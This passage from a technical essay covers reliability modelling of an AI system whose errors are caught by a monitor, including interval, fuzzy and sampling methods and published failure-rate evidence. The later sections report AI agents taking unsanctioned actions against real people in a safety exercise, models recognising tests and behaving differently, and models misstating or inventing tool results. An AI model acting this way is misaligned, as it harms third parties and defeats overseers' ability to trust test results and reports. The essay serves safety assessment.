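With m = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the MTTF is 92 periods at a = 0.001 and 91 at a = 1, but only 46 at a = 0.033. If the target were 60 periods, the system would meet it at both ends of the range but miss it in the middle. When errors are rare, the power supply usually fails before the model makes one, and when they are frequent, the first error usually comes while the monitor is still working. The MTTF has no deadline, so the time limit alone does not explain the hump in the earlier example.

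The method of Volk and colleagues doesn't cover the unreliability at time t, so an analyst whose target has a deadline has to use parameterised uniformisation or a random deadline instead.

### Intervals and fuzzy numbers

An analyst who has only a range for each rate can also build an interval Markov chain directly. Heck and colleagues note that verifying such a chain takes polynomial time, even with many intervals. Verification is this fast because it treats the intervals in different states as independent. For the repaired monitor, it would give 10.3 per cent, the same result as lifting without splits.

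Whether that figure is too pessimistic depends on whether the interval describes one unknown value of a or allows for several, which the analyst has to decide. If a is fixed but poorly measured, it can't be 0.5 in one state and 2 in another, so 3.5 per cent is the right maximum. But if the model's error rate can change when the monitor fails, perhaps because the monitor also filtered the model's inputs, the higher figure is correct.

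A fuzzy number describes a range in more detail by giving each possible value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how plausible or trustworthy the value is. For a rate of "about 0.1", the degree might be 1 at 0.1 and fall to 0 at rates of 0.01 and 1. The values with a degree of at least α form an interval called the α-cut. Raising α narrows the interval, so a fuzzy number amounts to a set of nested intervals.

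*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use this representation for static trees. A component failure never makes such a tree less likely to fail, so the failure probability is monotonic in every input. For each α-cut, the program runs an ordinary analysis with all inputs at their lower ends and another with all inputs at their upper ends, so ten cuts take 20 runs. Dang and colleagues tested 125 random trees averaging 239 nodes, and each took less than three seconds.

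They leave dynamic trees to future work, and the two-rate example shows why the same shortcut would fail there. Suppose m is exactly 0.1, the deadline is t = 1, and a is a fuzzy number whose highest cut is the single value 1 and whose widest cut runs from 0.01 to 10. The highest cut gives a 2.6 per cent probability of harm. The ends of the widest cut give 0.05 and 0.99 per cent, a range that doesn't contain 2.6. The error is easy to notice here because nested inputs should give nested results. It may be harder to spot when the probabilities at the ends surround the central one.

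Dang and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for any continuous function, the α-cut of the output is the range of the function over the box formed by the α-cuts of the inputs. An analyst can therefore carry out fuzzy analysis of a dynamic tree correctly by finding the range of a measure over a series of nested boxes. Lifting or parameterised uniformisation can bound each range, though each level may require many splits. In the example, the correct range for the widest cut is 0.05 to 2.9 per cent.

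Fuzzy arithmetic gives a combination of values the lowest degree of membership among them, so if ten rates each have a degree of 0.5 at some high value, the case in which all ten take those values also has a degree of 0.5. If the rates were independent random quantities, that combination would be very unlikely. Fuzzy results therefore tend to be conservative for systems with many components, and because degrees of membership are not probabilities, the results don't show how probable the worst case is.

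### Ranges that span several powers of ten

Lifting gives much looser bounds when intervals are wide. For the repaired monitor with m = 0.1, r = 10 and a between 0.001 and 1, the true maximum is 0.99 per cent, but the bound for the whole region is 90 per cent. When repair is fast and failures are rare, the bound for a narrower box is roughly the true value multiplied by the ratio of the upper end of a to the lower end. The bound for a box from 0.001 to 0.002 is therefore about as loose as the bound for one from 0.1 to 0.2, which is a hundred times wider.

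This makes it more efficient to split on a logarithmic scale. To keep the bound within about 10 per cent of the true value, the upper end of each box can be at most 1.1 times the lower end. Covering the range from 0.001 to 1 then takes 73 boxes. Boxes of equal width would all have to be as narrow as the lowest one, so the program would need almost 10,000. For two unknown rates over the same range, the numbers are about 5,300 and 100 million respectively.

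Programs that split only the undecided boxes avoid most of this waste because they leave the upper part of the range in large boxes. Halving still needs about ten rounds to isolate values near 0.001. Cutting each box at the geometric mean of its ends (the square root of their product) takes fewer rounds. For a range from 0.001 to 1, the first cut is then at 0.032 instead of 0.5.

The change is easy to make because lifting uses only the ends of each box, wherever the cuts fall. With an SMT solver, the analyst should keep the rates as the unknowns and change only the cuts, because replacing a by 10ˣ would introduce exponentials, which are much harder for a solver than polynomials.

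Jansen and colleagues define coverage as a share of the region's volume, which on an ordinary scale gives most of the weight to high rates. For one rate between 0.001 and 1, a program could report 95 per cent coverage while leaving every value below 0.05 undecided, which is more than half of the range on a logarithmic scale. With two such rates, the same coverage could leave undecided every combination in which both are below 0.22, or 61 per cent of the region on a logarithmic scale. If the true rates are as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1, the analyst should measure coverage in the logarithms of the rates, or check separately that the program has classified the low end.

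## Sampling rates from a distribution

Partitioning shows which rates meet a target, but not how likely the true rates are to be among them. An analyst who finds some values more plausible than others can express this as a probability distribution over the rates, which an interval can't do and a fuzzy number does only loosely. Monte Carlo sampling then turns the distribution of the rates into a distribution of the result. Song and Kim (2021), in *Mathematical Formulation and Analytic Solutions for Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, note that nuclear safety analysts use it widely. For a fault tree it takes four steps:

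1. Draw a value for each unknown rate from its distribution.
2. Solve the chain with these numbers and record the result.
3. Repeat, usually hundreds or thousands of times.
4. Sort the results. With 1,000 of them, the 500th estimates the median and the 950th estimates the 95th percentile. The share of results above the target estimates the probability that the system misses it.

Each run uses an ordinary chain with numerical rates, so the method needs no formula and works for every measure, including the unreliability at time t.

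### Sampling rates and simulating failures

Reliability engineers also use the name Monte Carlo for a different calculation, in which a program keeps the rates fixed, draws random failure times and counts how often the system fails. Because the rates are fixed, the simulated histories differ only by chance. In the two-rate example with a = 1 and m = 0.1, about 3,800 simulated periods estimate the 2.6 per cent probability of harm with a standard error of a tenth of its value. The simulation assumes that m is 0.1, so its results cannot be used to check that value.

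Step 2 can simulate failures instead of solving the chain, but simulation is slow when failures are rare. For a harm probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹, the same relative accuracy would take 20 billion simulated periods for each draw of the rates. Solving the chain takes the same effort however small the probability is.

A program can also draw new rates for every simulated history. This gives the correct average probability of harm, but it doesn't show how far the probability could be from that average, because it mixes the randomness of failures with uncertainty about the rates. For the company with 1,000 copies of one system, the program has to use the same draw for all the copies.

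### Lognormal rates and error factors

Analysts often give an uncertain failure rate a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the rate has a normal distribution. This suits a rate known to within a factor of ten, because the rate is as likely to be below a tenth of the median as above ten times the median.

The error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median. If σ is the standard deviation of the rate's natural logarithm, the error factor is e^(1.645σ). With an error factor of 10, σ is 1.40, and 90 per cent of the distribution lies between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. The mean is e^(σ²/2), or about 2.7, times the median, because the highest values raise the average far more than the lowest ones reduce it.

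This distribution fits the analyst from the first section who guessed m = 0.1 but would have been no more surprised by 0.01 or 1. Suppose a = 1 is known exactly. The probability of harm by t = 1 always rises with m, so each percentile of m gives the same percentile of the result. The 5th percentile is 0.26 per cent, the median 2.6 per cent and the 95th percentile 20 per cent. The mean is 5.2 per cent, so a company with 1,000 copies should expect 52 cases of harm. Using only the median of m would give an estimate of 26. If the target is a probability of harm below 1 per cent, there is about a 75 per cent chance that the system misses it.

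### One unknown behind two rates

With several unknown rates, the result also depends on whether the rates vary together. This can be seen without sampling from the small-rate formula amt²/2. Suppose a and m both have a median of 0.0001 and an error factor of 10, and t = 1. The logarithm of the result is then log a + log m plus a constant.

If the two rates are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. The standard deviation of the logarithm grows by a factor of √2, so the error factor of the result is 10^√2, or about 26. If both rates depend on the same unknown, so that a is ten times its median whenever m is, the standard deviation doubles and the error factor is 10², or 100.

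| Probability of harm by t = 1 | Independent rates | One shared unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Error factor | 26 | 100 |
| 5th percentile | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 95th percentile | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mean | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Sharing the same uncertainty between the two rates does not change the median, but it makes the mean about seven times higher than for independent rates. A program that samples the rates separately, as most would by default, will therefore understate the risk. In practice the rates are often only partly correlated. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the error factor is 54 and the mean is 2.7 times its value for independent rates.

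Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Apostolakis and Kaplan introduced it in *Pitfalls in risk calculations* (1981). It arises even if components fail independently given their failure rates. If an analyst estimates the rates of two identical valves from the same data, both estimates will have the same error.

*Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* (Song and Kim, 2023) gives the general formula for a system that fails only when all n of its components fail. If the components share one unknown failure probability X, the system's mean failure probability is E[Xⁿ], whereas treating their probabilities as independent unknowns gives E[X]ⁿ. For a lognormal X, the first is e^(n(n−1)σ²/2) times the second. At an error factor of 10, this ratio is about 7 for two components and about 360 for three, so assuming independence greatly overstates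 how much redundancy protects the system.

A South Korean reactor safety analysis shows the effect in practice. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency*, Kim, Park and Jang (2014) studied an accident in which the valves between the reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit and a low-pressure system fail, and the low-pressure system breaks. On the dominant route, two identical motor-operated valves must rupture, and their rupture rate had an assumed error factor of 50. Treating the two rates as one unknown raised the mean accident frequency from 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year, a factor of 286. Korean practice at the time was to leave the correlation out. Under the NRC guidance, analysts should include it or justify treating it as negligible.

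Uncertainty shared between rates can narrow the range of results as well as widen it. The eventual probability of harm in the two-rate example, m/(a + m), depends only on the ratio of the rates. With medians of a = 1 and m = 0.1 and an error factor of 10 on each, independent draws give a 90 per cent range from 0.4 to 72 per cent. If one unknown multiplies both rates, the ratio is fixed and the probability is 9.1 per cent in every draw. Assuming that all rates move together therefore does not guarantee a cautious result.

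For static trees, analysts can sometimes avoid sampling. They list the smallest combinations of failures that bring the system down and multiply the probabilities within each combination. A product of independent lognormal variables is lognormal, but their sum is not, so *Theoretical approach for uncertainty quantification in probabilistic safety assessment* (Song and Kim, 2022) approximates the distribution of the sum. This approach relies on failures being rare, as does the table above, whose formula ignores the hump that appears once a is close to 1/t.

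### The choice of distribution

An analyst who knows only the ends of a range still has to choose a distribution within it. Giving every value equal weight is also an assumption, because the resulting distribution depends on how the analyst expresses the quantity. The next table shows three such choices for the model's error rate a between 0.01 and 10, with m = 0.1 and t = 1. The target is again a probability of harm below 1 per cent, which the system misses when a is between about 0.24 and 9.9.

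| Equal weight for equal steps in | Probability that a is above 1 | Probability of missing the target |
|---|---|---|
| The rate a (uniform) | 90% | 97% |
| The logarithm of a (log-uniform) | 33% | 54% |
| The mean time to an error, 1/a | 0.9% | 4% |

All three analysts believe that they have assumed nothing beyond the range, yet one would reject the system and another might accept it. The log-uniform distribution has the advantage that choosing it for a rate is the same as choosing it for the mean time. It gives each power of ten equal weight, which is close to what people mean when they say they know a rate only to within orders of magnitude. But it is sensitive to the ends of the range. Extending the lower end from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the probability of missing the target from 54 to 32 per cent, although the analyst has learned nothing about the system.

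The shared-unknown effect also depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. In the 2023 paper, Song and Kim compare the lognormal with the gamma, the other common choice for failure rates, at the same mean and variance. They prove that the effect is never smaller under the lognormal. The two distributions give equal effects for two components, but for three components and an error factor of 10, their formulas give a factor of about 360 under the lognormal and 94 under the gamma.

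Kim and colleagues also repeated the valve calculation with a newer data source, which uses gamma distributions. Accounting for the valves' shared unknown failure rate then raised the accident frequency by a factor of only 4.3, to 5.5 × 10⁻¹² per year. The original data had given 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year for the same plants and valves, about 90,000 times as high. This difference is far larger than any refinement of the fault tree would have made. Part of it comes from the shape and width of the distributions, and the rest from their different means.

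### How many draws are enough

The number of draws needed to bound a percentile does not depend on the number of unknown rates. A single draw gives a result below the 95th percentile with probability 0.95, so the probability that n independent draws all do is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to 4.8 per cent at n = 59. The highest of 59 results is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with at least 95 per cent confidence, for any chain and any shape of distribution. The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying method in 1941.

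The same method needs 299 draws to bound the 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. With 93 draws, the range from the lowest to the highest result covers at least 95 per cent of the distribution with the same confidence. If all 59 results in a sample meet a target, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the distribution meets it.

With only 59 draws, the bound is loose when the distribution is wide. In the example with one shared unknown, the highest of 59 results is typically about six times the true 95th percentile. With 1,000 draws, the 39th highest result gives a bound with the same guarantee and is typically only about 40 per cent too high. A chain of a few thousand states usually solves in a second or less, so using only 59 draws makes sense mainly for models that take minutes or hours per run.

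Means are harder to estimate than percentiles because a few extreme draws dominate them. For the small-rate formula with independent rates, reaching a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 5,000 draws. If the rates share one unknown, it takes about 250,000, and 1,000 draws will usually give a mean that is too low. Latin hypercube sampling can reduce the scatter by spreading the draws evenly over each distribution. The argument behind the 59 runs assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to Latin hypercube samples.

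### Bands around a whole curve

An analyst may need the unreliability at many deadlines, such as the end of each month. Each draw of the rates then gives a curve of unreliability over time, and a useful summary is a band that has a known probability of containing the whole curve from a new draw. The 5th and 95th percentiles at each deadline don't give such a band, because a curve that lies between them in one month can fall outside them in another.

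Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates*, construct these bands with scenario optimisation, a method from control theory for making decisions based on a sample of possible cases. They start from a parametric CTMC and a distribution over its parameters, draw n sets of rates and solve the chain for each. The band has a lower and an upper limit at each deadline, and the program chooses these limits to minimise

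(sum of the widths at all deadlines) + ρ × (total distance by which results lie outside the limits).

ρ sets the penalty for results outside the band. Moving a limit inwards by one unit reduces the width by one unit but adds a penalty of ρ units for every result outside that limit. With ρ above 1, the band therefore contains every sampled curve. With ρ between 1/2 and 1, it leaves out the highest and lowest results at each deadline, and with ρ just below 1/2 it leaves out the next ones as well. Only the ranking of the results matters, so the method works for probabilities that span several orders of magnitude.

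The containment probability is the probability that a newly drawn set of rates gives a curve inside the band. Its guaranteed minimum depends on the complexity of the solution, which is the number of draws with a result outside the band plus the smallest number of other draws needed to keep the limits in the same place. For a single deadline and a band containing every result, the complexity is 2, because the lowest and highest results determine the band. If the complexity is low, a few of the draws would have produced the same band and all the others fell inside it, which is a good reason to expect that the next one will too.

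The theorem gives a lower bound on the containment probability, which is found by solving a polynomial equation. The equation involves the number of draws, the complexity and the chosen confidence level, but not the size of the chain or the shape of the distribution. With 25 draws and a complexity of 4, the containment probability is at least 61.5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, or 45.5 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence.

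In an epidemic model with unknown infection and recovery rates, a wide band computed from 100 curves had a containment probability of at least 79.4 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. For a much narrower band computed from the same curves, the guaranteed containment probability was only 7.5 per cent. The analyst can compute several such bands without solving more chains, and choose between a tighter band and a stronger guarantee.

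The bounds are conservative, but less so as the number of draws grows. For a fault tree of a railway crossing, Badings and colleagues compared them with the share of 1,000 further draws that fell inside the band. At 90 per cent confidence, the guaranteed share was 89.5 per cent with 100 draws, and the observed share was 95.4 per cent. With 800 draws, the shares were 98.6 and 99.5 per cent. Wilks' older rule gives a stronger guarantee for a single measure. At 95 per cent confidence, the range of 100 results covers at least 95.3 per cent of the distribution by this rule and about 91 per cent by the scenario bound, which must allow for a complexity not known in advance.

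The scenario approach has an advantage when there are many measures. For a fault tree with 25 deadlines and 100 draws, Badings and colleagues report a guarantee of 84.8 per cent for the whole curve, against 4.5 per cent from bounding each deadline separately and combining the bounds. Their detailed results pair the figures differently, giving 90.8 against 4.5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence and 84.8 against 1.0 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. Separate bounds give a weak guarantee because each may exclude different draws. Each of the 25 bounds may exclude up to 3.8 per cent of the distribution, so if no two exclusions overlap, as little as 5 per cent or so remains. In practice, the same extreme rates tend to push the curve outside its bounds at many deadlines at once, and the joint analysis takes advantage of this overlap.

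### Large fault trees

Sampling can handle more unknown rates than formulas or parameter lifting. Formulas have covered fault trees with up to three unknown rates, and parameter lifting has a practical limit of about 15. Badings and colleagues used sampling to analyse railway-crossing trees with 21 and 29 unknown rates and a version of HECS with 24.

Solving the chains took most of the time. One exact solution of the large HECS model took 15 minutes, so 100 draws would have taken 25 hours. An approximation solved all 100 in 194 seconds. It keeps only the states that the chain is reasonably likely to reach, and computes each failure probability twice, once as if all the removed states were failures and once as if none were. The program adds states until the two probabilities differ by less than 1 per cent. Computing the band then took another 33 seconds.

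Inexact solutions initially weaken the guarantee, because the band has to cover the whole interval for each result and any draw that might touch the edge of the band counts towards the complexity. On the railway tree with 29 rates, rough solutions gave a lower bound of 2.1 per cent on the containment probability, which is too low to be useful. Refining the 31 of the 100 solutions at the edge of the band raised the bound to 74.7 per cent.

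The method needs a chain without unresolved choices, and a rate that is zero in one draw must be zero in all of them. It is less clear how well the approximation performs on wide distributions. In the epidemic model, the standard deviation of the infection rate was 4 per cent of its mean, and in a model of a data buffer, the top of the widest range was three times the bottom. When rates vary by orders of magnitude, the states worth keeping differ from one draw to the next, so the program can reuse less of its work.

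### Which unknown accounts for the spread

The draws can also show which rate to test first. Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of the result among the unknown rates. The first-order index of the rate a is

Var(E[Y | a]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the result and E[Y | a] is its average over all the other rates when a is fixed. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the exact value of a. The total index adds the variance that a causes jointly with other rates. If it is close to zero, the analyst can safely fix a at any value in its range.

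These indices cover the whole distribution, so they reflect the effect of the error rate a, which the derivative at a = 1.8 does not show. In the two-rate example with t = 1, if a is log-uniform between 0.01 and 10 and m is log-uniform between 0.05 and 0.2, then a accounts for about 91 per cent of the variance in the log probability of harm, and m for about 9 per cent.

The indices depend on whether the result is expressed on a logarithmic or an ordinary scale. For the small-rate formula with independent rates and error factors of 10, each rate accounts for half the variance of the logarithm. On the ordinary scale, each rate alone accounts for 12 per cent of the variance, and the other 75 per cent comes from draws in which both rates are high. The logarithm is usually more informative when probabilities span powers of ten, because a few extreme draws dominate the variance on the ordinary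 scale.

Estimating the indices takes many more runs than estimating a percentile. The standard scheme draws two independent samples of N sets of rates. For each rate, it then builds another sample by copying the first and replacing that rate's values with those from the second. With k rates, this takes N(k + 2) runs. For the 24 unknown rates of the large HECS model and N = 1,000, that is 26,000 runs, or about 14 hours at the speed of the approximation. The scheme assumes that the inputs are independent. If one unknown determines several rates, the analyst should treat that unknown as the input and compute the rates from it.

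### What the guarantee depends on

Suppose an analyst concludes, with 99 per cent confidence, that the probability of harm is below 1 per cent for at least 90 per cent of the distribution of failure rates. The 1 per cent reflects chance in when components fail, the 90 per cent reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the rates, and the 99 per cent allows for an unrepresentative set of draws. None of these figures accounts for the possibility that the distribution itself is wrong. Taking more draws reduces sampling error but does not correct the distribution.

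The main objection to sampling rates from a distribution is that a precise distribution can give a false impression of knowledge. This is most serious where knowledge is poorest. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) treats ignorance as a separate category, in which nobody can meaningfully specify a distribution or even a plausible range. On this view, intervals don't solve the problem either, since they also need a range. The review nevertheless finds that probabilistic methods remain predominant.

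Defenders of sampling argue that requiring a result to hold for every possible parameter value can be needlessly pessimistic. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022) give the example of a drone that can deliver its load in most weather but not in a rare storm. Requiring success in all weather would ground the drone permanently, so they instead require success on, for example, 90 per cent of days. Their method needs only samples from the weather distribution, which weather records provide, and no formula for it. The number of samples does not depend on the number of parameters, and one of their models has 900 parameters.

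The argument is convincing for weather but does not transfer directly to a failure rate. Weather changes from day to day, so a 90 per cent guarantee means success on nine days out of ten. If a monitor's fixed failure rate lies in the bad 10 per cent, the target is missed every day and in every copy of the system. There are also no records of other values that this rate could have taken, so the distribution has to express a degree of belief.

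The NRC guidance accepts that interpretation, describing a Bayesian distribution as a measure of the current state of belief, and allows expert judgement where data are scarce. It prefers distributions to intervals because an analyst can carry them through the model to obtain a mean and a spread. For new reactor designs without an operating history, it expects greater uncertainty in the parameters. This approach answers the charge of false precision only if experts make their distributions wide enough, and an expert who has never seen a component fail has little evidence for choosing the width.

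A more cautious approach is to compute the result for every distribution consistent with what the analyst is willing to assert. One way to do this is with a p-box, a pair of cumulative curves between which the true distribution must lie. Kutej and Rass mention p-boxes as a complement to the methods in common use. For example, suppose an expert will say only that the monitor's rate m is as likely to be above 0.1 as below it, and has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 1. With a = 1 and t = 1, there is then a 5 per cent chance that the probability of harm exceeds 20 per cent, whatever the shape of the distribution.

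The mean probability of harm is less certain. It ranges from 2.2 to 13 per cent across the distributions that fit the expert's median and 95th percentile. It is lowest when the lower half of the distribution is at zero, the next 45 per cent at 0.1 and the rest at 1. It is highest when the lower half is at 0.1, the next 45 per cent at 1 and the rest at rates so high that the monitor fails at once. The lognormal distribution with the same median and 95th percentile gave 5.2 per cent. The system misses a target of a mean below 1 per cent under all of these distributions. Whether it meets a target of 10 per cent depends on the shape of the distribution, and determining that would require more evidence about the monitor.

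## What is known about the failure rates of AI components

Evidence about a failure rate usually consists of the number of failures counted (k) and the amount of use observed (T), which reliability engineers call the exposure. Developers and testing bodies have begun to publish such counts for AI systems. Some of these counts determine the failure rate to within a factor of two under the conditions in which they were collected, but the rate under other conditions can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

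### From counts to a range

If a component fails at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failures during exposure T is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is 3.0. After a test without failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the rule to 100,000 chat responses, where a behaviour with a true frequency of 0.003 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

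This rule gives no lower bound. To get one, an analyst can start from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known. For a failure rate λ, this prior is proportional to 1/√λ. After k failures in time T, the rate has a gamma distribution with shape k + ½ and mean (k + ½)/T.

| Failures counted | 5th percentile of the rate | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020/T | 1.9/T | 980 |
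| 1 | 0.18/T | 3.9/T | 22 |
| 3 | 1.1/T | 7.0/T | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.8/T | 16/T | 2.8 |
| 100 | 85/T | 118/T | 1.4 |

When a test records no failures, the lower end of the 90 per cent range comes almost entirely from the prior. A flat prior, which gives all rates equal weight, would reduce the ratio of the upper end to the lower from 980 to 58. This matters in the two-rate example because a low error rate a makes eventual harm more likely. If the model runs for one period without an error and m is 0.1, the 90 per cent range for a is 0.002 to 1.9, and the probability of eventual harm falls from 98 to 5 per cent across that range. The 98 per cent comes from the lower end, so it depends more on the choice of prior than on the test result.

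These formulas also assume that somebody notices every failure. The monitor in the two-rate example fails silently, so an operator's log will contain no monitor failures, whatever the value of m. Engineers have to test for them, for example by feeding the monitor known errors at regular intervals.

Imperfect detection raises the bound. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI audited about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would reliably find a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This gives a bound of 20/T instead of 3/T for T conversations, or about 0.003 per cent. With perfect detection of a single known behaviour, about 100,000 conversations would have given the same bound.

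### Hours, tasks and calls

A fault tree needs rates per unit of time, but most failure counts for AI systems are per response, per task or per test run. If each call to a model fails with probability p and the system makes c calls an hour, the probability of no failure in t hours is (1 − p)^(ct). For small p this is close to e^(−pct), so the failure rate is pc per hour.

Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI chat model, misstated or invented the results of its tools in 207 of every 100,000 responses. That is about one failure every two days at ten responses an hour, or one every three minutes at 10,000 an hour. Because the hourly failure rate depends on the call rate c, an analyst who is unsure how heavily customers will use a system should treat c as another unknown.

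If the monitor's failures also depend on the number of calls, c multiplies both a and m, which leaves the eventual probability of harm unchanged. But when the rates are small, doubling the number of calls makes harm by a deadline four times as likely.

If 8 per cent of tasks fail, this corresponds to a rate of −ln(0.92), or 0.083 per task, which the analyst must divide by the length of a task in hours to get a rate per hour. The rate per task does not show when failures occur within a task. If most occur after many steps, a system that runs longer tasks will have more failures per hour.

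### Counts from ordinary use and from tests

The largest published failure counts come from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues had another model grade the last response in each sampled conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the frequencies ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 responses. Unsafe help with self-harm, one of the rare failures, occurred at 3.7 per 100,000, or about 26 cases in 700,000 conversations. The upper end of the 90 per cent range for that rate is less than twice the lower end, but the range does not account for any mistakes by the grader.

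Counts from safety tests are usually smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs, or 8 per cent. The 95 per cent sampling interval is 4.5 to 14 per cent, so the upper bound is about three times the lower.

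This average describes none of the models well. Nine of the ten runs were with Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model (21 per cent). One was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3 per cent), and none were with the five other models, out of 44. The interval is also too narrow because it assumes independent runs, and AISI found that some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. If the ten runs amounted to only three independent cases, the 90 per cent range would span a factor of 6.5.

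Most of the uncertainty comes from applying the figure to other settings. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look unsolvable by permitted means. AISI states that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. If an analyst believes that the frequency in deployment could be ten times higher or lower than in an adjusted version of the test, adding the sampling error widens this factor only from 10 to about 11. Repeating the same test many more times would therefore hardly reduce the uncertainty.

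### How well test results transfer

Stress tests can be very far from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues report results for GPT-5.4 both on prompts that had caused trouble before and in production:

| Type of unsafe content | On difficult prompts | In ordinary use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 150 |
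| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.11% | 61 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0046% | – |

Dividing every rate in the test column by the same number does not give the rates in the production column. Stress tests can also underestimate production failure rates. For example, the test found no extremist content, but users received some.

Test results can also mislead because models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of those from each group of traditional tests and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will fail more often in deployment than in testing.

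Replaying real conversations works better. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and graded those responses to forecast how often each behavior would occur after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual frequency. The worst was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which happened 21 times as often as forecast. Differences between the replay software and the live system caused most of the large errors. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

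Because outside analysts do not have these conversations, Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They report that 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production frequency. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. An outside analyst can therefore estimate the rate of an ordinary chat failure to within about a factor of ten, but has a much weaker basis for estimating an agent's failure rate.

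### Failures too rare to count

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Two methods get more information from the same number of tests by using the probability of a failure as well as whether it happened.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model produces harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then correct for this by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 originally and 1 in 10 after the change, about 50 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001,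 the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would most likely have found no harmful ones.

In tests on real models, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But each estimate applies to one request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A component's failure rate is an average over everything users send, so a precise estimate for one wording is weak evidence of that rate.

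*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines how the probability of a bad answer varies between requests. It estimates this probability for each request in a test set, then extrapolates from the ten highest values to the highest value in a much larger set. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The highest probability should then be about 0.2 per cent among 10,000 requests and about 1.7 per cent among 100,000.

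Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten for 86 per cent of the misuse cases. The method improves on the rule of three because an analyst can make a forecast from a test set with no failures. Jones and colleagues tested it only on larger samples of the same kind of request, so their results don't support forecasts for other kinds.

### Expert judgement and robots

Analysts turn to experts when no suitable failure counts exist. Kutej and Rass list the unknown failure rate of a new technology and disagreement between expert estimates as typical examples of epistemic uncertainty. In the table of counts, a single observed failure gives a range that spans a factor of 22. An expert who knows a rate to within a factor of ten either way gives a wider range, which spans a factor of 100. If the experts have all read the same few incident reports, asking more of them helps less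 than counting more failures.

Robotics has a method for combining expert judgement with scarce data. *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) estimates ranges for the rates of events during a mission and uses these ranges as the rates in a continuous-time Markov chain. The model then gives a range for results such as the probability of completing the mission. The test case is a robot that inspects and repairs underwater structures. A summary of the work, *Robust Bayesian Verification*, describes one estimator for regular events and another for events that have happened once or never, such as a catastrophic failure. The estimator for rare events uses a partial prior, so the expert does not have to specify a full distribution.

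The expert in the previous section, for example, gave only a median of 0.1 and a 95th percentile of 1 for the monitor's rate m. Before any testing, the mean of m could be anything above 0.095, because the top 5 per cent could lie at arbitrarily high rates. If engineers then watch the monitor for ten periods and see no failures, the mean could still be almost zero, but it can't exceed about 0.13 under any distribution that fits the expert's statement. The test therefore removes the very high rates without requiring the analyst to choose a distribution, though the expert's two numbers still have to be right.

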